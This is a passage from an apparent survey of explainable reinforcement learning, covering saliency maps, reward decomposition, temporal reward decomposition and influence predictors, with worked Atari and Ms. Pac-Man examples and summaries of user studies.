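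Heider proposed that we can recognise a real intention by whether someone tries other means when the first fails. Miller illustrates this with Lombrozo's example of Romeo, who would climb over a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. Spectators can test agents the same way by looking for situations where the usual route to the supposed goal no longer works.

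The CoinRun agent would have passed an easy version of this test, because it got around various obstacles on its way to the coin. It failed only when the researchers moved the coin. Ordinary play seldom includes such a change, so watching more levels of the same kind would only have made a spectator more confident that the coin was the agent's goal. An inferred goal is therefore least reliable in situations unlike those already seen, which is where an operator most needs it.

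People can also be wrong to assume that an agent has a plan. They can't tell from one good move whether the agent looked ahead or has learned to respond that way to similar positions. Baier and Kaisers quote Sequeira and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that agents which don't search through possible futures have no need to plan, and that the "why" behind their decisions is lost during learning. The later findings on Sokoban and chess networks show that this doesn't hold for all such agents.

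People are also more likely to see behaviour as intentional when it breaks a norm. In an experiment by Knobe that Miller describes, a company chairman starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had done so intentionally, but only 23% did when it helped. If people judge agents the same way, they may think an agent that takes a teammate's supplies meant to harm the teammate, but put a favour down to luck, even though both could be side effects of collecting reward.

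De Graaf and Malle argue that because people attribute human traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the same terms they use for people. A program that answers "I wanted the cherry" would meet this expectation, whether or not the answer reflected how it chose its move.

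## Marking the parts of the screen that affect a choice

One way to test whether the cherry in Ms. Pac-Man affected the agent's choice is to erase it from the screen and see whether the agent's output changes. A saliency map shows the results of many such tests in one picture, with the strongest colour on the parts of the screen that affect the output most. People can look at such a map without knowing about neurons or Q-values, but it is harder to say what they can conclude from it.

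### Blurring the screen piece by piece

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method for agents that have both a policy and a critic. The method blurs a small region of one frame and runs the network again on the altered frame. The more the output changes, the more colour the region gets. The method repeats this across the whole screen.

The altered frame I′ mixes two pictures:

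I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask, a grid of numbers that are close to 1 at the chosen point and fade to 0 around it. The new frame is therefore blurred near that point and unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before it turns them into probabilities. The double bars with the square mean that one squares the change in each score and adds up the results. Suppose an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 0.5. With the ball blurred, it gives them 1.0 and 1.5. Each score has changed by 1, so S = ½ (1² + 1²) = 1.

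The researchers make a second map for the critic by using its value estimate instead of the action scores. They test every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network.

They chose blurring because other ways of removing information tend to add some. For instance, a grey square over part of a photograph might make an image classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves it on the screen but makes its position less certain.

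To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose reasons for acting they already knew. They added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to copy those moves. A control group trained with random values in the same pixels. Both groups played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly differed, however, and showed that the first group depended on the hint pixels.

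The team then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent, and 58.1% did so after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. The test was also an easy one for saliency maps, because the clue was a row of dots that should have been irrelevant to the game.

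### Gradients and whole objects

An older method uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. For a Q-value, the saliency of every pixel comes from one derivative:

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

Using the gradient is much faster than running the network hundreds of times, but it requires access to the network's internals. The resulting maps are also hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the gradient can point towards changes that make no physical sense, such as a pattern of faint specks that no game would display.

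Iyer and colleagues argued that people think in terms of objects. Their program finds each ghost, dot or cherry by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then paints over one object at a time with the background colour. An object's saliency is the Q-value of the chosen action with the object minus the Q-value without it. If the Q-value is 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, its saliency is −3. The sign shows whether the object raises or lowers the expected reward. Greydanus and colleagues' formula squares the changes, so it loses the sign.

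The Ms. Pac-Man experiment with the cherry used these maps. Of the participants who saw object maps instead of screenshots, 60% correctly predicted that the character would keep going down, and their explanations focused on the dots below. So the agent's Q-value for "down" did depend on the dots, which the screenshots could not show.

Over all ten clips, however, the maps made no significant difference. Participants with maps correctly predicted 58.0% of the moves, and those with screenshots 56.5%. Maps helped in two clips and screenshots in one. The maps used shaded shapes to mark what affected the agent's choice, but they left out the maze walls and did not make clear what each object was. In a separate task, all 40 participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Iyer and colleagues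 suspect that more training in reading the maps would have helped.

### Isolating the chosen action

An object can change the Q-value of the chosen action without being a reason for choosing it. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White's bishop traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing that queen makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. Both earlier methods therefore mark it as important.

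Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), looks for features that affect the chosen action in particular. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Then it removes a feature, which changes the state from s to s′, and measures how far the probability of the chosen action â falls:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

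Next, it leaves out the chosen action and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. It compares these rescaled probabilities before and after the removal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D is 0 if the other actions keep their proportions and grows as they shift. The final score combines the two measurements:

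K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last line is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

In an invented example, Ms. Pac-Man can go down, left or right, and the agent picks "down". Erasing the dots below lowers only the Q-value of "down". Erasing a ghost on the right raises only the Q-value of "right". Erasing the picture of a spare life lowers all three Q-values equally.

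| Erased | Down | Left | Right | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Dots below | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Ghost on the right | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Spare life | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

SARFA correctly ignores the spare life, although Iyer and colleagues' formula would mark it. It scores the ghost only slightly below the dots, because the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number, which is still Δp. Puri and colleagues want features like the ghost to score low, since they affect an action other than the chosen one. That makes sense for someone asking what is good about going down, but not for someone asking why the agent didn't go right, since the ghost is the only reason it didn't.

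Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 club-level chess players, who solved puzzles with or without a map of the winning move. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map and 72.41% with a SARFA map. With blur-style maps they solved only 40.84%, apparently because these marked many pieces unrelated to the tactic. The paper says that maps made with Iyer and colleagues' formula were marginally better than none, but the reported accuracy with those maps is 24.60%, so one of the two statements must be wrong. The experiment doesn't show that players understood the chess program any better, because a map of the winning move can help them solve the puzzle by showing them where to look, even if they learn nothing about how the program chose the move.

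In another test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than the earlier methods did. But this test measures whether a map is plausible to chess experts, whose reasons may differ from the program's. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, tried instead to measure how faithful a map is to the agent's own reasons. They blanked out the pixels each method ranked as unimportant and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. On Breakout, three newer gradient-based methods scored between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.39 for blurring and 0.27 for SARFA. On Pong, all five scored between 0.15 and 0.17. The maps that people find easiest to read may therefore not be the most faithful, though blanking out pixels produces pictures the agent never saw in training.

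Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limits of SARFA. It only removes things, so it can't show that an empty square mattered, and empty squares often matter in chess. It also tests features one at a time, so if two objects give the agent the same information, erasing either one may change nothing, and both will look unimportant.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

People usually infer more from a saliency map than that the highlighted region affects the output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. These were gradient maps, blur maps, object maps, and maps produced by an attention module inside the agent's network, as in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019). In all 46 claims, researchers took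 the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support.

Some of the claims resemble the stories people told about Heider and Simmel's triangles. In one, an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" because its map shifts from the cars to the counter showing how few are left to pass. In another, an agent in a submarine game sees a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how an experiment could prove such claims false.

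The list also includes several claims by Greydanus and colleagues. Their Pong agent usually won with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. While it set up this shot, its map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always behaves the same way. The guess is reasonable, and changing how the opponent moves could test it.

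Annasamy and Sycara ran one of the three such tests in the survey. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra dot right beside a route it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the dot and made its usual moves.

Atrey and colleagues wanted to make this kind of test routine. They first rewrite a claim so that it names the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. Then they change the game itself using Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games. Painting over a brick changes only the picture and can produce a frame that the game would never draw, whereas moving the brick in Toybox makes the game draw a proper frame. If the agent has learned the concept in the claim, its saliency should follow the object to its new place. The researchers tested three claims this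 way, each with gradient, blur and object maps.

The first claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at a "tunnel", a hole that good players knock through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and hits many bricks. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the area around the tunnel, and several papers had concluded that the agents aim at it. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, and the highlight did not reappear there, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. Saliency on the tunnel weakened as they slid the bricks left and strengthened as they slid them right. The agent's output depended on where the tunnel was, so the maps could not support a general claim that it had learned to aim at tunnels.

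The second claim was about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the size of the drop varied widely. The saliency of the score stayed almost the same throughout. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they did not show which changes would ruin its play.

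The third claim was that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. The researchers had formed this impression by watching the maps, but their tests did not support it. In 1,000 frames of play, they found at most a weak relationship between an enemy's distance and its object saliency. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the relationship practically disappeared, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039.

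The Breakout result is more open to dispute than the other two. An agent might rely on a tunnel on the side where it usually digs one and have learned nothing about tunnels elsewhere. The original map would then be correct for its own frame, and only the generalisation would be wrong. Atrey and colleagues also tested one kind of agent on two games, and say they chose the agent arbitrarily because they were studying the method.

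They still see a use for saliency maps as exploratory tools, which suggest hypotheses that other experiments then have to test. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way. Some of their Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed that the ghosts barely affected the agents' choices. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that getting caught carried no penalty.

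### Adding up saliency and testing it

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to limit how freely saliency maps can be interpreted. They added up each object's saliency over a fixed set of frames and tracked the totals during training, rather than interpreting a few striking frames. Their main method passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it. They repeated the main results with gradient and blur methods and checked them against the agents' behaviour.

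The researchers trained ten agents to play Breakout with each of four learning algorithms. Agents trained with the deep Q-network or a close variant of it ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents from the two algorithms that train a policy and a critic. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first two kinds of agent lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other two played as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above made no measurable difference to any of the agents. The deep Q-network variant normally scored about as well as the two robust kinds, so nobody could have found its weakness from its scores alone.

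The team also built versions of Pong with a second ball. When the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents had trained in a version where the second ball was worthless, but it still had some saliency for them, and they sometimes chased it.

The same approach worked for a control task in which a simulated arm with 26 muscles presses whichever of four buttons matches a colour on a display. The agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. When the researchers trained other agents with buttons that moved, saliency on the buttons rose significantly. These agents also performed far worse, so moving the buttons made the task harder as well as preventing the agents from relying on fixed button positions.

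These comparisons are better grounds for trusting saliency than a convincing picture, because each one includes a change in the agents' behaviour. They also support more modest conclusions than "the agent aims at tunnels". The recolouring test shows that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show what they use the bricks for.

Tests like these are indirect because the network's true reasons remain unknown. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that the hint-pixel test avoided this problem only because Greydanus and colleagues had planted the reason themselves. They propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console, which is complicated but fully known. Their software copy reproduces 64 games exactly and lets researchers calculate gradients through the console's workings. So far they have used it to trace how joystick input affects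 the screen. A method that gave wrong answers about the console would be hard to trust on a neural network, though one that passed could still fail there.

### The same bright ghost for different goals

Even a perfectly faithful map would not show what the agent is trying to do. Towers and colleagues trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent with rewards for staying alive and another with rewards for losing a life. Both have to react to a nearby ghost, so blurring the ghost should change both agents' action scores, and it would appear bright on both maps. A spectator who assumes that the agent is trying to survive would see either map as confirmation.

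An object map could separate these two agents, since the ghost would lower the first agent's Q-value and raise the second's. The map would not separate agents as easily if their different goals favoured the same objects. If the Q-value falls when the dots disappear, the agent may expect points for eating them, or it may have learned that corridors with dots tend to be safe. Like a Q-value, the map's single number for the dots could come from many different future rewards. Researchers have therefore tried showing other information alongside saliency, such as short video summaries of the agent's play or a breakdown of the expected reward by type, which was used in a user study that Saulières describes.

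## Splitting the expected reward into understandable parts

The Q-value for a right turn in Ms. Pac-Man may combine points for dots, points for eating a ghost and a penalty for losing a life. In a method called reward decomposition, programmers train the agent to estimate each kind of reward separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a racing game. The overall Q-value for a swerve doesn't show whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash, but separate estimates would.

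Reward decomposition suits games whose reward is already a sum. The reward for OpenAI Five, which plays the battle game Dota 2, adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. Programmers usually give an agent only the total, but for reward decomposition they also give it the separate amounts.

### From one Q-value to several

Suppose that the reward k steps ahead is the sum of dₖ for dots, gₖ for ghosts eaten and hₖ for harm to the player. The Q-value is then

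Q = E[ (d₀ + g₀ + h₀) + γ·(d₁ + g₁ + h₁) + γ²·(d₂ + g₂ + h₂) + … ]

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the terms can be regrouped by type:

Q = E[ d₀ + γ·d₁ + … ] + E[ g₀ + γ·g₁ + … ] + E[ h₀ + γ·h₁ + … ]

Each part is itself a Q-value that counts only one type of reward, and the parts add up exactly to the original. A program can draw each part as a bar. In this invented example, Ms. Pac-Man can turn left or right:

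| Reward type | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Ghosts eaten | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Danger | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The agent turns right because 6 is more than 5. The bars show that it gives up dots and accepts more danger for the chance to eat a ghost, while the totals alone suggest a close decision between similar options.

Three bars are easy to compare, but a game with ten types of reward would give a spectator twenty bars for every pair of actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that justifies the choice, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation. They first add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 4 for dots and 3 for danger, for a total of 7. Then they add up the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds that total, which here takes only the ghost advantage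 of 8.

The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. To find them, the rule drops the smallest advantage in the set, adds up the rest, and selects the fewest disadvantages that outweigh that total. In the example, no advantages remain, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the larger one. The explanation is then "right, for the ghost, despite fewer dots", which leaves out the danger.

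Suppose instead that turning right had advantages of 5 for ghosts and 4 for fruit, against disadvantages of 6 for dots and 1 for danger. The ghosts alone would not outweigh the 7 points of disadvantage, so the explanation must include the fruit too. Without the fruit, the advantage would be only 5, which the 6 for dots outweighs by itself, so the explanation again leaves out danger. The shorter explanation is quicker to read, but it can omit something a cautious user would want to know. In the first example, it omits danger even though turning right is four times as dangerous as turning left.

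### One future for all the parts

An ordinary trained agent estimates only the total expected reward, so an agent that shows the parts as bars has to learn them, usually with a separate network or output for each reward type. Training is similar to a deep Q-network's, except that each part has its own target, which is the reward of that type plus the discounted estimate for that type in the next state.

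That next estimate depends on what the agent does next. An earlier method called HRA, designed to speed up learning, calculates each part's estimate as if the agent's next move will be the best one for that part's type of reward. The estimate for dots is then based on the agent going after dots, and the estimate for ghosts on it hunting ghosts. The agent can't do both, so the bars describe futures that can't all happen.

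Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the effect in a small grid world with gold bars, cliffs, a monster and a treasure that ends the game. An agent trained with HRA reached the square directly below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. A bar chart of its expected rewards showed that, for every move except the one onto the treasure, it expected to get the treasure later and some gold as well. Taking the treasure immediately would forfeit that gold, so the agent kept putting it off, although it never went for the gold either.

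Their own method finds the next action with the highest total, then uses that action to update every part. They prove that this leads to the correct parts if the program stores a separate number for every state and action and tries them all often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but networks trained this way came very close to the true values in the grid world, which was small enough to calculate them.

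The bars also helped the researchers understand an agent that lands a spacecraft in a simulator. The agent received a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and shaping rewards, which guide learning by rewarding progress such as slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. The agent landed well. Even near the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of speed and distance, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence, although a programmer watching the landings could easily have concluded that the agent was avoiding a crash.

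### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

These were case studies for people who build agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) instead studied 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. Most of them (97) had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games.

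The researchers built a small game so that everyone considered the same decisions. Each map had four quarters, and the agent had to attack the object in one of them. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. It learned six types of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", and trained for 30,000 games.

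Participants saw the game and score alone, or with saliency maps, reward bars or both. The saliency maps showed how much changing an object's properties, such as its health or whether it was a friend, affected each bar. A tutorial described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages the interpretation of saliency that Atrey and colleagues criticised in the same year. The tutorial described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score.

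In a two-hour session, each participant went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic concepts, worth 25% each, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for errors.

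People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = .005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect). The bars also made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who hadn't (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of .05 (p = .086). But neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

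The two explanations drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps. But maximising the score was one of the four basic concepts, and the tutorial had told people that the bars were predictions of the score, so some of those 36 may have repeated the label without understanding any particular decision better.

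Predicting the agent's actions was a harder test, and no group improved at it over the 14 decisions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone who had only the bars got the first of these two wrong. The agent's own health was crucial there, and the researchers think people needed the saliency maps to see that.

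At another decision, 77% expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened an ally, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Most of those who predicted this correctly had seen the bars, and one explained that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank. The bars helped here by correcting a human assumption about what matters in a battle.

At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. At one of these, someone without an explanation correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets, and got it wrong. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. People with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for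 the other three groups combined.

So people can give a better general description of an agent without predicting its next move any better. The descriptions covered the whole session, while each prediction required people to weigh four particular objects before seeing the bars for that decision. They had to guess the values from the bars of earlier decisions. Saulières reports that later projects have combined reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation, including the video summaries of an agent's play.

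### The fear of hitting allies

Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. All 8 had seen the bars. The researchers called this paranoia, since the trained agent didn't seem to attack allies unless it had no other choice.

The cause was the learning algorithm, SARSA. During training, the share of random moves fell from 90% to 10%. SARSA bases its target on the agent's next move, even when that move is random, so the Q-value estimates the future reward of an agent that keeps making random moves. The random moves stop once training ends, but the estimates still include their consequences.

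Suppose that two of the four objects on every map are allies and that the agent loses 100 points for hitting one. If 10% of moves are random, 5% of all moves will hit an ally by accident, an average loss of 5 points per move. With the study's discount factor of 0.9 and a game that never ends, the future losses come to 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 45 points. The bar for damage to allies would show −45 for an attack on an enemy, although the finished agent would never hit an ally.

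A penalty of 45 on every action would not change which action has the highest total. But an action that brings the agent's death closer reduces the number of future accidents, so the false penalty makes dying look better than it is. The participant with the highest-scoring description made a similar connection. They wrote that the agent gave its own destruction a positive long-run value, so it attacked the largest base to take the most damage and spare its allies.

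The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues avoids this problem by basing each target on the best next move instead of the move the agent makes. In the strategy game, though, the bars were useful because they revealed the mistake. They accurately showed how the agent chose, since it did so by adding up these numbers, but anyone who read them as a forecast would have expected attacks on allies that never happened. About half the participants saw bars, and most of those who did didn't mention the problem.

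### When the reward should arrive

Bars for dots and ghosts don't show when the agent expects to earn the points. In 2024, Towers and colleagues proposed Temporal Reward Decomposition, which splits the Q-value by time instead. For each action, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all the expected reward after that. These numbers add up to the Q-value.

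Take the earlier choice between 10 points three steps later and 5 points at once. With γ = 0.9, the lists for the two actions, starting with the present step, are

later reward: [0, 0, 0, 7.29]

immediate reward: [5, 0, 0, 0]

A user can now see that the agent will wait for the larger reward. With γ = 0.7, the first list becomes [0, 0, 0, 3.43], and the user can see that the agent takes the 5 points because discounting has shrunk the later reward. If the program removes the discount before showing the list, the first action's list shows a 10 three steps ahead.

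The lists also distinguish some futures that have the same Q-value. An action that brings 9 points after two steps has the list [0, 0, 7.29, 0], which differs from the list for 10 points after three steps. But each entry is an average, so a 50% chance of 20 points after three steps has the same list as a certain 10, and the list doesn't show how much risk the agent is taking. Towers and colleagues suggest that a later version could predict a range of possible rewards for each step.

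Their drone can fly up to a treasure chest or down along a row of coins. The list is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. They put this into words by explaining that the drone goes down because its discount factor makes it prefer the sooner rewards.

The network learns the list by comparing its estimates from one step to the next. A reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so the current estimate for three steps ahead should match the next state's estimate for two steps ahead, discounted by one more step. The target for the first entry is the actual reward.

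The researchers retrained existing deep Q-network agents for three Atari games, and the agents played about as well as before. In Ms. Pac-Man, one retrained agent scored 2,756 and the original 2,433. Training ran about 10% slower. For long games, each output can cover several steps, so six outputs of five steps each cover the next 30 steps. The lists describe the retrained agent, which may sometimes choose different moves from the original even though their scores are similar.

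In a scene from Space Invaders, an agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. These agents count every gain as 1, so the expected reward at a step is also the estimated probability of scoring at that step. The agent was highly confident of the rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its prediction of the fourth reward was spread over about ten steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired than if it waited. After that reward, the expected rewards for the two actions were practically the same, so the choice made little difference in the long run.

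A saliency map can also show what affects a single entry in the list. In Breakout, the reward expected at the next step depended strongly on the ball, while the reward expected 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. An ordinary saliency map for the total expected reward would have combined these effects.

The 2024 paper did not test any of this on users. In his thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) describes these three uses as explanations for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. For everyone else, he has a language model summarise the expected rewards in words. This summary was one of the four methods that 100 people compared in 2025.

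*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the work of Juozapaitis and colleagues by splitting the Q-value by time as well as type, with an estimate for each type of reward at each coming step. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, these estimates could show whether the danger on the right comes before or after the ghost. If it comes before, the agent is taking a risk to reach the ghost. If it comes after, the chase may end somewhere risky. The bars alone show −4 in both cases. The full set of estimates needs a larger display, with 30 numbers per action for three types and ten steps.

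### The chance of success

A robot with a single task may need only one number to explain its actions, the probability that it will succeed, which people already understand. It could explain a left turn with "this way I have a 90% chance of reaching the table". If the robot's only reward is 1 point for finishing the task, and future rewards aren't discounted, its Q-value is this probability, because the Q-value is the average of ones for success and zeros for failure.

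With discounting, the Q-value combines the chance of success and the time needed to succeed in one number. Suppose γ = 0.9, the left route always succeeds after ten steps, and the right route succeeds after three steps but only half the time. The Q-values are 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for left and 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36 for right, so the robot goes right. To report the probabilities, a program has to estimate them separately, for example by learning a second value without a discount or by counting how often earlier attempts succeeded after the same action in the same state.

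The robot would then have to justify taking a route with a 50% chance of success over one with a 100% chance. Both figures are accurate, but they leave out the reason for the choice, which is that the robot was trained with a discount factor that favors earlier rewards. An operator would probably want to know this, since that discount factor may not suit the job. A success probability is therefore a good explanation only if the robot's choices depend mainly on the chance of success. The probability also doesn't show what might go wrong.

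### Models trained alongside the agent

The methods that split a Q-value require programmers to change how the agent learns. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and train extra models on the same experience. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns how strongly one source of reward affects each state. Its estimate U follows the rule

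U(s, a) = |r| + γ · max U(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that source only, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so U is high near a dangerous staircase as well as near a goal.

When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along them. It then states the main difference in a prepared sentence, such as that the upward route passes close to the stairs and going down "feels safer". Users who can't retrain the agent could still block the stairs in response.

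These influences aren't parts of the agent's Q-value. Because the rule takes a maximum, the influence of the stairs is calculated as if the agent will head for them, much as each part in HRA is calculated as if the agent will act to suit that part's reward. A high value shows that the danger is within reach, even if the agent's policy avoids it. In the first experiment, the influence models also used a discount factor of 0.5, compared with the agent's 0.99, so they gave distant rewards far less weight.

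The researchers checked how well the models matched the agent by subtracting the negative influence from the positive one for each action and picking the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's choice in 72% of all cases, in 83% of cases where at least one influence was above a set threshold, and in over 90% at higher thresholds. The explanation is therefore more reliable near a goal or a danger than in the open space between them.

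In the user study, 81 people watched an agent in a small grid world move towards a green square, past coloured shapes that might be dangerous. They guessed whether the agent would go up or down. After each participant guessed in the first round, the survey chose the dangerous shape to make that guess wrong, so that everyone had a mistake to learn from. The same shape stayed dangerous in the next two rounds.

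| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values for both routes | 66.7% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

The experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but their lead over Q-values and heatmaps wasn't statistically significant. People also found them easier to understand, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for Q-values and 3.0 for heatmaps. They had the highest average rating on every question except the one about trust.

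The experiential explanations had an important advantage in this comparison because they named the dangerous shape. People given Q-values saw only that one route averaged 9.85 and the other 9.69, and had to work out why. Naming the shape may be just the help a non-expert needs, but an ordinary sign reading "blue is dangerous" might have worked equally well. One participant asked what made the purple circles "feel safer than the blue squares".

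A second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and an agent that collects materials and builds tools to dig up a diamond. In the study, described in the journal version of the paper (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 96 people predicted the agent's choices before and after an explanation. The researchers replaced the game's pictures, making a zombie look like a duck and the diamond like an electric torch, so that nobody could rely on knowing Minecraft. The agent had 15 influence models, for things such as wood, iron and health.

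With experiential explanations, the share of correct predictions rose from 40% to 71%. It didn't change for people who saw the agent's values for the two options, or for people who got no explanation. But the right answer was the option linked to the strongest influence, and the explanation had just listed the strongest influences, so a participant could do well by remembering that the agent would build a table next, without understanding why. The study shows that people could use the listed influences but not the bare values. It doesn't test whether they could predict what the agent would do in a new part of the game.

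### Who names the rewards

Reward bars and influence models both depend on someone naming the types of reward, usually before training. This is easy when the game already awards points for different things, but those types may not match what a user wants to know. In the invented Ms. Pac-Man example, there is a bar for danger only because the agent receives a penalty for harm. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied received no penalty for getting caught, so reward bars for them could have shown dots, ghosts and fruit, but not danger. A risky corridor would have affected these bars only indirectly, because an agent that loses its last life collects nothing more.

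Whoever chooses the reward types also decides which trade-offs people will see. A designer could put all of Ms. Pac-Man's points into one bar, or give separate bars to dots in the left and right halves of the maze. Both give the correct Q-value, but only the separate bars would show that the agent is moving to the half with more dots. In Go, where the usual reward is for winning, there is only one type. Splitting the reward by time doesn't require named types, but it wouldn't help much in Go either, since the reward comes at the end of the game.

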